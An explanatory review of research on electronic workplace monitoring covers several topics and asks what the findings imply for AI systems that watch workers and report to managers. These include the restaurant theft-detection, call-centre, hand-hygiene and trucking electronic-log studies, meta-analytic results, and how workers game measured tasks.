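# What research on workplace electronic monitoring predicts for AI systems that watch people and report to supervisors

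## What is electronic monitoring at work, and what does an AI monitor add?

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse what workers do. Examples include software that counts a clerk's keystrokes, a scanner that times a warehouse picker and a camera that films a driver. The definition in *EPM 20/20*, a 2020 research review by the psychologist Daniel Ravid and three colleagues, also covers information only indirectly related to job performance, which can include a worker's location or email.

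An AI monitor is an AI system that observes people, interprets their behaviour and sends alerts, scores or summaries to an overseer, someone with authority over them. At work the overseer is usually a manager. In a school it may be a principal, and in an AI company a safety team. Most research on workplace monitoring concerns older tools that counted or timed things, so how much of it applies to AI monitors depends on what they do differently.

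### From keystroke counts to algorithms

The modern term goes back to *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. It defined electronic work monitoring as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". The office estimated that employers used computer statistics in evaluating 4 to 6 million American office workers. Computers counted data-entry clerks' keystrokes, telephone systems timed operators' calls, and sorting machines recorded how many letters each mail clerk processed. These jobs consisted of a few tasks repeated many times, and the equipment often already recorded the transactions.

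Employers collected far more data than they used. A health insurance specialist told the office that insurers collected computer statistics on about 80% of the people in the industry but used them to measure individual performance for only about 20%. The machines also could not interpret conversations, so a supervisor had to listen in to check whether an operator was courteous. Telephone companies had done this for more than 80 years and called it service observation.

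*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) relays another group's account of the stages since then. Analogue supervision was followed by logs of keystrokes, mouse clicks and applications, then tracking of email and web use, then cheap sensors built into the workplace. In the latest stage, algorithms sort workers into profiles that inform decisions about hiring, promotion and discipline. The pandemic sped up these changes because managers wanted to keep track of people working at home. The US Government Accountability Office's *Digital Surveillance* records the nickname "bossware" for such tools and connects their spread with remote work.

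The Office of Technology Assessment expected monitoring to spread from clerical work to professional jobs, and it has. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients, and a college writing instructor whose administrators read her comments on students' essays.

### How researchers classify monitoring

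Early studies often only compared monitored people with unmonitored people. Their results conflicted, which *EPM 20/20* took as a sign that monitoring has several dimensions. It classifies monitoring by four features, which Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*.

Purpose means the reason the employer gives for monitoring. An employer may say it monitors to appraise performance and prevent losses, to help people learn, or to keep administrative records and protect safety. The classification uses the word "surveillance" only when the employer gives no reason. Much of the later evidence depends on the difference between evaluative monitoring, which an employer uses to judge, reward or punish, and developmental monitoring, which gives people feedback they can learn from. Both can use the same equipment. A trainer may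 play a recorded call back to the agent who made it, or a manager may use the same recording to set the agent's bonus.

Invasiveness is how far monitoring intrudes on privacy or autonomy. It depends partly on how many things the employer tracks and whether the data describe individuals or groups. In the classification, thoughts, feelings and physiology are the most invasive things to track, followed by the body and its location, then task performance. Limiting who can see the data makes monitoring less invasive, as does giving workers some control over when it happens.

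Timing, which the researchers call synchronicity, covers both when a system collects data and when it gives feedback. It can record continuously or now and then, and it can give workers the results at once or in a monthly report. Transparency is how much workers know about the monitoring, from nothing to every detail.

### The economic case for watching

Economists usually explain monitoring through agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act on its behalf. An employer wants effort but often sees only results, which also depend on luck, colleagues and customers. Workers know how hard they worked, and monitoring reduces this advantage by letting the employer see more of what they do.

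In a simple version of the argument, let *g* be what a worker gains by slacking for a day, *p* the chance that the employer notices, and *L* what the worker loses if dismissed for it. A purely self-interested worker puts in the effort when *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If slacking is worth $20 and the job is worth $2,000 more to the worker than the next best option, the employer needs to notice more than one lapse in a hundred. If it notices only one in two hundred, the job has to be worth more than $4,000 extra, which may mean higher pay. An employer that monitors more closely can therefore get the same effort for lower wages.

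The argument assumes that what the system records tracks effort, and that being watched doesn't weaken people's other reasons for working well. Either assumption can fail. *Your boss is watching you* (Knowable Magazine, 2026) describes a review by the psychologist Cornelius König, who found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance.

### From the headset to the manager

Burger King's assistant Patty is a voice in the headsets that restaurant employees wear. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the company's owner was testing Patty in 500 US restaurants in February 2026. Patty tracks how friendly employees are, though much of what it does has little to do with watching staff, such as reciting recipes and telling the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke.

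The first step is to capture what employees say. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes software that transcribes conversations as employees talk on the headsets they already wear to take drive-through orders, so no one has to decide to start listening.

The next step is inference, in which the software searches the transcript for phrases that the company has chosen as signs of friendliness, such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome to Burger King". This step turns a record of speech into a claim about how someone treated a customer, and it leaves out most of the circumstances, a loss researchers call decontextualisation. An employee who patiently calms an angry customer without using the phrases will register as less friendly than one who recites them all in a bored voice. The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners* reports that Burger King is working on capturing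 tone of voice as well.

Accounts conflict about the next step, the score or summary. Entrepreneur describes a politeness score for each interaction, which managers can see. eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* describes aggregated figures on how often staff use the phrases, and summaries for each location. Burger King told the Associated Press that the function is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". These accounts could be consistent if the software scores each conversation and managers normally look at totals. Even then, a restaurant's figure for one hour may describe a single person if only one employee was taking orders.

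The report reaches the overseer when a manager asks Patty how the restaurant is doing on friendliness. The manager then decides whether to praise the crew, coach someone or do nothing. Burger King calls Patty a coaching tool, so its declared purpose is developmental, but a manager who can see the figures could also consider them when assigning shifts. If traffic noise drowns out a "thank you", the manager sees a slightly lower number and can't tell from it that the microphone missed the phrase.

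### What AI adds

In 1987, a computer could time every call an operator took but could not process what the operator said. A supervisor could judge courtesy, but only on the calls he or she had time to hear. AI monitors remove much of this trade-off between coverage and understanding because they can process the content of everyone's conversations at once. A curt reply at the end of a long shift, which a supervisor would probably have missed, now goes into the record.

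AI monitors also infer states that no one can observe directly, such as mood, tiredness or intent. In a recent survey, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked managers about tools that included software for monitoring the content or tone of conversations and software for monitoring fatigue or alertness. An employee whom the software labels irritable will find that harder to dispute than a keystroke count, because there is nothing to recount and the employee's own word may carry little weight.

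The least visible change an AI monitor brings is that it selects what the manager reads, since no manager will read several hundred transcripts a day. Keystroke reports also left things out, but by a fixed rule that both clerk and manager could state. An AI system that writes summaries decides what to include each time, and the manager may never learn what it omitted. In terms of agency theory, the employer knows more about the worker than before but now depends on a monitor whose work the employer cannot easily check.

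### How common monitoring is

The best current estimate for the United States is that 68.5% of workers report some form of electronic monitoring at least some of the time. It comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,273 workers that the polling firm YouGov ran in July 2024 for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024). About 45% reported cameras, 37% productivity tracking and 27% location tracking. Of those who regularly used a computer, tablet or smartphone for work, 52% said their employer monitored it. Black workers (82%) and Hispanic workers (73%) reported monitoring more often than White workers (65%), a difference that Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the jobs and industries they work in.

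With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the headline figure by two or three percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether workers know they are monitored. US employers mostly do not have to disclose monitoring, so some workers will have been unaware of it, and others may have wrongly assumed they were monitored.

European figures look lower, partly because the surveys ask narrower questions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Its report, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), found that 37% had their hours monitored automatically, 36% used cards that track entry, exit or movement, and 14% worked under cameras that monitored their activities. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports from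 the same survey that 12% said their employer monitored their calls or emails. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which worded the question differently, 17% said a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent.

Managers report much higher numbers. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 of them in six countries and found that 90% in the United States worked for firms with at least one monitoring tool, compared with an average of 67% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 32% in Japan. But a firm counted as an adopter even if its only tool recorded working time and covered just a handful of staff. None of these surveys isolates AI monitors, and the OECD notes that many of the tools it counted may involve no AI. The 68.5% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of American workers who believe their employer monitors them electronically in some way, but not of the share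 whom an AI system judges.

### How to read a correlation and a meta-analysis

Much of the evidence on what monitoring does comes as a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to +1. At zero, knowing one says nothing about the other, at least along a straight line. Suppose half of a group of workers are under monitoring and *r* between monitoring and stress is .10. Pick one monitored and one unmonitored worker at random, and the monitored one will be the more stressed about 56 times in 100, where no relationship would give 50. An *r* of .30 raises that to about 67, and .50 to about 79. (These conversions assume that stress follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.)

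A correlation does not show what caused what. If monitored workers are more stressed, monitoring may be the cause, or employers may tend to monitor jobs that were already stressful. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to be monitored or not, though often for only an hour in a laboratory.

A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate. Ravid and colleagues gathered 73 independent samples covering 17,512 people. They included unpublished theses because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Larger studies count for more in the average. If a study of 100 people finds *r* = .30 and a study of 900 finds zero, the weighted average is .03, while the unweighted average is .15. The researchers then corrected for imprecise measurement, which makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. They divided the observed correlation by the square root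 of the questionnaire's reliability, so a correlation of .10 with a reliability of .80 becomes .11.

The result usually comes with two ranges. The 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect, and if it includes zero, the true average could plausibly be zero. The 80% credibility interval shows how much the true effect varies between settings. An average of zero with a credibility interval from −.25 to +.25 would mean that monitoring noticeably helps in some settings and noticeably harms in others. Researchers then look for moderators, which are features such as purpose or transparency that might explain why the effect differs.

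## Does monitoring improve work or reduce rule-breaking?

Across pooled studies, monitored people perform no better on average than unmonitored people and break rules slightly more often. But some field studies found large improvements, including in restaurants where software flagged theft and in hospitals where badges recorded hand-washing. These two studies tracked single acts that a till or a sensor could check, while most of the pooled studies looked at work in general. That difference explains only part of the conflicting results.

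### The pooled results

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that monitoring would correlate with better performance, but the data did not support it. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also examined counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate acts that harm the employer or break its rules, such as stealing or working slowly. The table gives their average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

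| Outcome | Samples | People | All studies | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −.01 (−.06 to .03) | −.03 (−.09 to .04) | .04 (−.03 to .11) |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | .11 (.05 to .17) | .00 (−.11 to .10) | .16 (.10 to .23) |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) | −.10 (−.23 to .04) | −.13 (−.20 to −.06) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | .09 (.02 to .16) | one study only | no separate estimate |

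The correlation between monitoring and stress is .11. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in stress between people that goes along with monitoring, which is about 1%. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people are exposed to it for hours a day over many years. That is reasonable if the effect lasts, but people may get used to monitoring.

The average effect of monitoring on performance is close to zero and fairly precisely estimated. Even at the top of the interval, the average monitored worker would perform only about 0.06 standard deviations better than an unmonitored one (a standard deviation measures how far individuals typically fall from the average). But Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true effects vary across workplaces with a standard deviation of .10. If those effects follow a bell curve, about four in five fall between −.14 and +.12,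 so some employers could see a modest benefit and others modest harm.

The figure for counterproductive behaviour needs more caution because it comes from only 11 samples, and the workers themselves or their colleagues reported the behaviour. Employers may also monitor more closely where people already break rules, which would produce the same correlation. Siegel and colleagues instead favour the explanation that workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust and try to get even. Their view has some support from an experiment, described two sections below, in which monitored participants cheated more.

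A 2020 draft of the meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues was slightly more favorable to monitoring than the published version. The draft found a correlation of .11 between monitoring and task performance, with an interval from .03 to .19. On a broader measure that included learning and helping colleagues, the correlation was .05 and the interval just included zero. The published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), covers 94 samples and 23,461 people and concludes that there is no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Both teams drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

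Earlier reviews had found more positive results. Carroll (2006) pooled studies in which employers used monitoring to give feedback and found a positive correlation between monitoring and performance. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Backhaus also found a positive relationship, which is why Siegel and colleagues expected one.

### Could opposite effects cancel out?

Cornelius König, who worked on the 2022 meta-analysis, later reviewed the wider literature in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024). He again judged the overall effect on performance neutral, and suggested that opposite effects may be cancelling each other out, which statisticians call suppression. Monitoring might make people work harder but also care less about the job, and an average of zero would hide both effects.

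Some figures that Siegel and colleagues collected for another purpose allow a rough check. In a large database of organisational research, performance correlates .19 with job satisfaction, −.11 with counterproductive behaviour and .01 with stress. Multiplying each figure by monitoring's own correlation with the same outcome gives the size of the knock-on effect:

- through job satisfaction, −.10 × .19 is about −.02
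- through counterproductive behaviour, .09 × −.11 is about −.01
- through stress, .11 × .01 is about zero.

The total is around −.03. This calculation treats correlations as causes and ignores overlap between the routes, so it probably overstates the harm. A hidden benefit of about .03 would offset it. A much larger benefit could stay hidden only if monitoring also did harm in some way these three measures miss, such as by drawing attention away from the parts of the job that no one counts.

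### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five American chains. Between 2010 and 2012, all of them installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches till records for signs that servers are stealing. In the most common scam, a customer pays for a drink, and the server moves it on the system to a new table that has ordered the same thing. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. Each week the program sent the manager a list of suspected thefts with the servers' names. Its designers set it to flag only blatant cases to avoid false accusations, and the suspected thefts it flagged averaged just $108 per restaurant per week.

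The order in which restaurants got the program was set by the schedule of the vendor's installation team, so it was not random, but it had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change at each restaurant after installation with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. If theft fell by $30 in restaurants with the program and by $6 in those without it, the estimated effect would be a $24 reduction. The vendor also ran the program on older records, so the researchers could count thefts from before installation that no manager had seen.

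Detectable theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%, while revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Drink sales rose by 10.5%. Because drinks carry profit margins of at least 60%, Pierce and colleagues calculated that the extra drinks alone would raise a typical restaurant's operating profit by more than a third. To check whether their method would find effects where there were none, the researchers randomly reassigned the installation dates among restaurants 60 times for each outcome. False effects appeared once or twice at most and were much smaller than the real one.

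The gain in revenue is more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Some of the gain could come from a drop in thefts that the program's conservative criteria missed. But tips on card payments also rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 14.8% of the bill, which suggests that service improved. Pierce and colleagues think servers who could no longer steal tried to make up the lost income by selling more and earning better tips.

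Most of the improvement came from people who already worked there. Estimates comparing the same servers before and after installation were about as large as those for whole restaurants. Managers seldom fired anyone, because training replacements was expensive and the reports implicated a large share of their staff. Servers whom the older records linked to theft became more likely to leave, apparently by choice, since departures did not rise in the two weeks after an alert. Servers with no recorded theft got over 10% more hours.

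Managers began receiving weekly rankings of servers' productivity at the same time as the theft reports, and the rankings might have raised sales on their own. Bartenders were not ranked but improved about as much as servers did, so the rankings are unlikely to be the main cause. The weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, but some restaurants' records ended before their third month, so the later figure describes a different group of restaurants. The researchers could not see whether servers who stopped taking cash started taking food or alcohol from the stockroom.

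In the version published in 2015, Pierce and colleagues consider other explanations for the rise in sales. Servers may have had more attention for their work once they stopped stealing, or may have found the workplace fairer. They may also have believed that managers were now watching everything more closely. If that belief caused much of the increase, the gain could shrink as servers learn what the program cannot detect.

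### Call centres where someone looks more often

Call centres record almost everything their staff do, but supervisors and assessors listen to only a few calls. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave (2014) examined whether staff perform better when someone looks at the recordings and figures more often.

Bhave studied 4,207 calls taken by 248 representatives of a financial services company over three months. An outside firm rated randomly chosen calls from 0 to 100 and gave the representatives their results soon afterwards. Each representative's ratings were 4.35 days apart on average. After Bhave controlled for the previous score and the customer's attitude, each extra day between ratings was associated with a score 0.04 points lower. By this estimate, a representative rated monthly would score 1.2 points lower than one rated daily, or 22% of a standard deviation. Most gaps were shorter than ten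 days, so the monthly figure assumes that the trend continues well beyond most of the data.

In a second study, 24 supervisors in two other call centres reported how often they used monitoring data on each representative and rated that person's work. Separate quality departments scored the calls. Frequency of use correlated at .18 with the supervisors' own ratings but only .05 with the quality departments' scores.

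A weak correlation could hide a real benefit if supervisors monitor struggling representatives most. Bhave tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a supervisor monitors but should not affect representatives' work in any other way. The factors were the supervisor's length of service, general willingness to trust people, and opinion of how useful and easy to use the system was. Using only the differences in monitoring that these factors predicted, Bhave estimated that each one-point increase in use on a five-point scale was associated with a call-quality score almost 3 points higher out of 100.

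The method assumes that the factors, such as a supervisor's length of service, affect performance only through monitoring. But longer-serving supervisors may also be better coaches, and Bhave's statistical checks cannot fully rule this out. The estimated gain of almost 3 points, compared with a correlation of .05, relies heavily on that assumption.

Supervisors who used the monitoring data more often also rated their representatives as more helpful to colleagues, but they did not report fewer long breaks or less time-wasting. Supervisors reported little such behaviour in the first place, so it had little room to fall. Every representative in both studies was monitored throughout, so Bhave's results concern the value of using the data more often and leave open whether monitored staff outperform unmonitored staff.

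### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hospital staff clean their hands less than half the times they should. Staats, Dai and colleagues followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years to see whether electronic monitoring would change this (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2015). More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that identified them when they used a sanitiser dispenser, and the system recorded over 20 million occasions when someone was supposed to clean their hands. The units began tracking individuals at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of tracking from that of wider changes, such as a public hygiene campaign.

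UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before tracking began to 46 at launch, an increase of more than 60%. Workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until month 20, then declined. By the end of the third year it had returned to its first-month level, which was still well above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that at this rate the gain would take ten years to disappear.

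Nine units stopped tracking individuals, although their dispensers went on counting. Hand-cleaning in those units fell, and it settled below the level from before monitoring began, a result that Staats and colleagues call surprising. UCLA Anderson Review puts the drop at 35 uses a day per bed before monitoring to 28.4 afterwards. (It gives 28.4 as the original starting level across the units too, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

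These are counts of dispenser use. Hand cleaning is meant to prevent infections, but more dispenser use does not guarantee fewer infections.

### Crowding out

The researchers suggest that crowding out, in which outside control weakens a person's own motive to act well, explains the fall below the starting level. Suppose a nurse would clean their hands 40 times a day from a sense of duty. Monitoring adds another 20, but over time it weakens the sense of duty enough to remove 8. The total during monitoring is then 52, so the hospital sees only an improvement. When monitoring stops, the 20 disappear at once and the lost 8 do not come back, which leaves 32.

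The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring signals mistrust and that workers may respond by putting in less effort. Hengchen Dai, one of the hospital researchers, applies this idea to caregivers in Washington University in St. Louis's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Dai suggests that fear of penalties may have replaced the caregivers' internal motivation, so that neither remained once monitoring ended. But the team did not measure motivation, and Dai acknowledges that they lacked the data to study the psychology.

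The drop may have other explanations. Switching off the badges may have convinced staff that the hospital no longer cared about hand hygiene. Some caregivers may have come to rely on the tracking as a reminder. The researchers also did not choose the nine units at random. A unit might stop monitoring because its managers had lost interest in hygiene or had run short of money, and either could reduce hand-washing on its own.

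In the same study, units with better hand hygiene before monitoring gained more from it, which fits poorly with crowding out. If staff in those units were acting on their own motives, and monitoring displaced those motives, the units should have gained less. Staats and colleagues link the larger gains to stronger social norms in those units, and a norm that colleagues enforce on each other may survive monitoring better than a private sense of duty. Crowding out is still a plausible explanation for what happened in nine hospital units, and testing it would require asking caregivers about their motives before, during and after monitoring.

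### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the meta-analysis did not include the two largest improvements described above. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand hygiene, even though these met their criteria, because hand hygiene is a single well-defined behaviour while most work has many parts. The restaurant study is also missing from their list of included studies, though Bhave's is on it.

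Other field research suggests that monitoring can reduce specific, checkable violations. Pierce and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in call centres, in which more frequent audits led some workers to invent fewer donations. They also cite research on corruption in which people who faced closer checks on one kind of misconduct turned to another. Teachers whose attendance was monitored showed no such shift. Better compliance with a rule may also fail to achieve the rule's purpose, as happened when the US made electronic logs compulsory for truck drivers.

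But a narrow, measurable task is not enough for monitoring to improve performance. Laboratory tasks are often narrower than restaurant work. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made as many paper aeroplanes as they could. Yet the average effect of monitoring on performance in laboratories was −.03, which is close to zero. A student already folding paper as fast as possible has little room to improve, whereas with hand-washing and theft, people knew exactly what they should do, often didn't do it, and could change at will.

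The effect of monitoring also depends on how difficult the task is. In the experiments that Bhave reviews, monitored people tended to do better at simple tasks but no better, or worse, at complex ones. Psychologists explain this through social facilitation, the theory that an audience makes people more alert and tense, which helps with easy work and interferes with hard work. The average effect across both kinds of task could well be near zero. If this theory is right, the good results from dispensers and tills are a poor guide to how monitoring would affect a pharmacist or a teacher.

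Monitoring has little relationship with performance in either laboratory or field studies. The eight field samples in Siegel and colleagues' analysis gave a correlation of .04, slightly higher than the laboratory figure, but both intervals include zero and they overlap heavily. The setting makes a bigger difference to stress, which had no relationship with monitoring in the laboratory and a correlation of .16 in the field, perhaps because students in an hour-long experiment have no job to lose. Short studies can also overstate the benefits of monitoring. A researcher who left the hospitals after 20 months would have reported steady improvement and missed everything that followed.

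Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, but only three of the field studies were, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the setting and how much from the study design. The field correlation between monitoring and stress may partly reflect which jobs employers choose to monitor. For performance, the bias could go in either direction. Monitoring will look less effective than it is if employers watch weak performers more closely, and more effective than it is if the employers that monitor also manage well in other ways.

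Siegel and colleagues describe one of the few field experiments, in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when the airline gave them a specific limit to meet. The restaurant and hospital studies lacked random assignment, but their staggered starting dates provide some of an experiment's protection against these biases and make the results hard to dismiss as coincidence.

Another possible explanation is that monitoring helps only when someone acts on the data. Bhave's results suggest this, since all the representatives were monitored and those whose data received more attention seemed to do better. The pooled evidence so far gives this idea little support. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring correlated with performance at .05 when the system gave feedback and −.02 when it did not, and the intervals overlap. Performance targets made no difference either. Only six samples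 included feedback and four included targets, so these comparisons could miss a real effect.

The kind of feedback may matter more than whether workers get any. Siegel and colleagues suggest that many systems mostly tell workers things they can't use, such as how much work they have already done. But a person can act on the ratings in Bhave's first study, where the outside firm scored 20 aspects of a call, including whether the representative obtained the right information and explained things thoroughly.

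Most restaurant managers who received reports avoided confronting individual servers and instead announced the program or mentioned it in conversation. That seems to have been enough to change behaviour, perhaps because servers now expected the manager to know if they stole. Servers who stopped stealing could also make up the lost money by working harder for tips, which were a large part of their income. A cook on a fixed hourly wage would not have had that reason to work harder.

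Staats and colleagues conclude from the decline in hand-washing that managers cannot "monitor and forget". This advice is sensible, but neither the hospital study nor the restaurant study assigned some managers to follow up on the data and others to ignore it, so we don't know how much of each improvement depended on what managers did.

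## How do people adapt to or game what is measured?

People who know what a monitor records often change their behavior to suit it. Sometimes the employer wants this change, as when hospital staff clean their hands more often because their badges track them. At other times people game the measure, which means they improve the number while what the employer wanted it to track stays the same or gets worse.

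People respond to measurement in four main ways:

- They shift effort to what the monitor counts. A call-centre agent under pressure to keep calls short may rush customers off the phone without solving their problems.
- They hide activity. A worker may use a forbidden shortcut and switch to the official method when a manager walks past.
- They fabricate signals, for example with a device that moves a computer mouse while its owner is away.
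- They avoid monitored tasks or places. An employee who dislikes having software score every conversation may swap out of drive-through shifts.

Some of these responses are harder to detect than others. When people shift effort toward what is measured, every entry in the record can be accurate, so checking the data for errors won't reveal the shift. Fabrication makes the record false, and an auditor can sometimes prove it. Hiding and avoidance leave gaps that are hard to notice unless someone knows what should have been recorded.

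### Shifting effort to what is counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The simplest form of agency theory treats effort as a single quantity. One of the paper's examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and helping students write and speak well.

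A simplified version of the model has two tasks. Let *a*₁ be the worker's effort on the measured task and *a*₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. Each unit of effort on either task brings the worker a return of 1, perhaps from pride in the work or hope of promotion. The employer then adds a bonus of *b* for each unit of *a*₁. The effort costs the worker

½(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2γ*a*₁*a*₂).

The parameter γ (gamma) measures how much the tasks compete. When γ is positive, effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, as happens when both draw on the same limited time and attention. There is no such effect when γ is zero.

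The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives two equations:

*a*₁ + γ*a*₂ = 1 + *b*

*a*₂ + γ*a*₁ = 1

Their solution is *a*₁ = (1 + *b* − γ)/(1 − γ²) and *a*₂ = (1 − γ − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²). A larger bonus, *b*, increases effort on the measured task and reduces effort on the other whenever the tasks compete. The table shows what happens when γ is 0.5 and the employer values the unmeasured task three times as much as the measured one.

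| Bonus *b* | Measured effort *a*₁ | Unmeasured effort *a*₂ | Total effort | Value to employer (*a*₁ + 3*a*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A bonus of 0.5 doubles the measured figure and raises the worker's total effort by 25%, so the worker would look busier to a manager who checked. But the employer gets less of what it values and also has to pay the bonus. At a bonus of 1, the worker stops doing the unmeasured task.

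With these values, a bonus reduces the total only if γ is above one third. At a γ of 0.1, the same bonus of 0.5 raises the total from 3.64 to 3.99, because the worker does only slightly less of the unmeasured task. A bonus would also help at a γ of 0.5 if the employer cared equally about both tasks. No one knows the value of γ for a nurse or a pharmacist, so the model can't predict whether a particular system will backfire. To judge that, an employer would need to find out how much the unmeasured work matters and how much the measured work reduces it.

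A manager who praises workers with high scores or questions those with low ones makes the measured task more worthwhile, as a cash bonus would. If some workers respond by doing more of what the employer counts and less of everything else, this could explain part of why monitoring has a near-zero average effect on performance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model adds random measurement error and workers who dislike risk. A bonus based on an unreliable measure makes pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate workers for that. Their main results are that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task, and that the case for rewarding any one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure.

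They also suggest that employers give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A call centre could set a speed target for staff who only reset passwords and none for staff who handle complaints. This works only where the tasks can be separated. A pharmacist who notices that a patient looks ill while checking a prescription is doing both kinds of task at once.

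### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The two-task model shows how this happens. Without a bonus, the worker always puts equal effort into both tasks, so a manager who sees *a*₁ can multiply it by four to get the total value. Once the manager pays a bonus for *a*₁, it rises to 1.33, and the same rule gives a total value of 5.33 when the true value is 2.33.

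The popular version of the law is too strong. Detected theft became a target in the restaurant study, and sales still rose. A measure loses its meaning to the extent that people can change it more easily than they can change what it stands for. Adding "thank you" to a script takes almost no effort, so software that scores friendliness by counting such phrases is easier to game than a thermometer in a freezer.

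### Truck drivers and the electronic log

US rules limit how long truck drivers can work, to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all drivers have had to use electronic logging devices. The Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

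*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to 1 September 2018 to test whether this happened. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared eight of these companies with small companies, most of which had waited until the law required the devices, using the same difference-in-differences method as the restaurant study.

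Drivers broke the hours rules much less often. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of all inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% in the first months, then to 2.5% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. Drivers who ran a one-truck business changed the most. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the share of these drivers' inspections that found an intentional violation, such as a false log, fell from 10.6% to 8% and then to 6%, a 43% drop overall.

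But the same drivers also drove less safely. Unsafe driving violations include speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 of these violations a week by one-truck businesses in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, a 44% increase. At large companies, the increase was 6.5%. The University of Arkansas summary of the published study gives a smaller increase of 26% for one-truck businesses.

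Scott and colleagues explain this through offence displacement, a concept from criminology in which people who face closer checks on one offence switch to another. Most long-distance drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles an hour, has to average about 65 to cover the same distance within the legal limit of 11 hours. The device recorded the hours accurately, but it was not intended to detect drivers making up the lost income by driving faster.

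The expected safety gain did not appear. One-truck businesses had 11.6% more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same period of 2017, while large companies had slightly fewer, a drop small enough to be chance. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, a 2019 working paper, adjusts for freight volume and the numbers of registered companies and inspections. It concludes that small companies' crashes did not fall relative to those of large companies and may have risen, though the evidence for a rise is weaker.

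The study cannot show for certain that the mandate caused the unsafe driving. Unlike the restaurant software, the mandate took effect everywhere on one day, so anything else that affected small companies differently in 2018 could distort the comparison. An index of freight spending is only a rough guide to how many miles small companies drove. If each of their trucks travelled further that year, violations and crashes would have risen even if no one drove worse. The records also contain only the offences that inspectors noticed, and inspectors who found fewer faults in drivers' logs may have written up more speeding instead.

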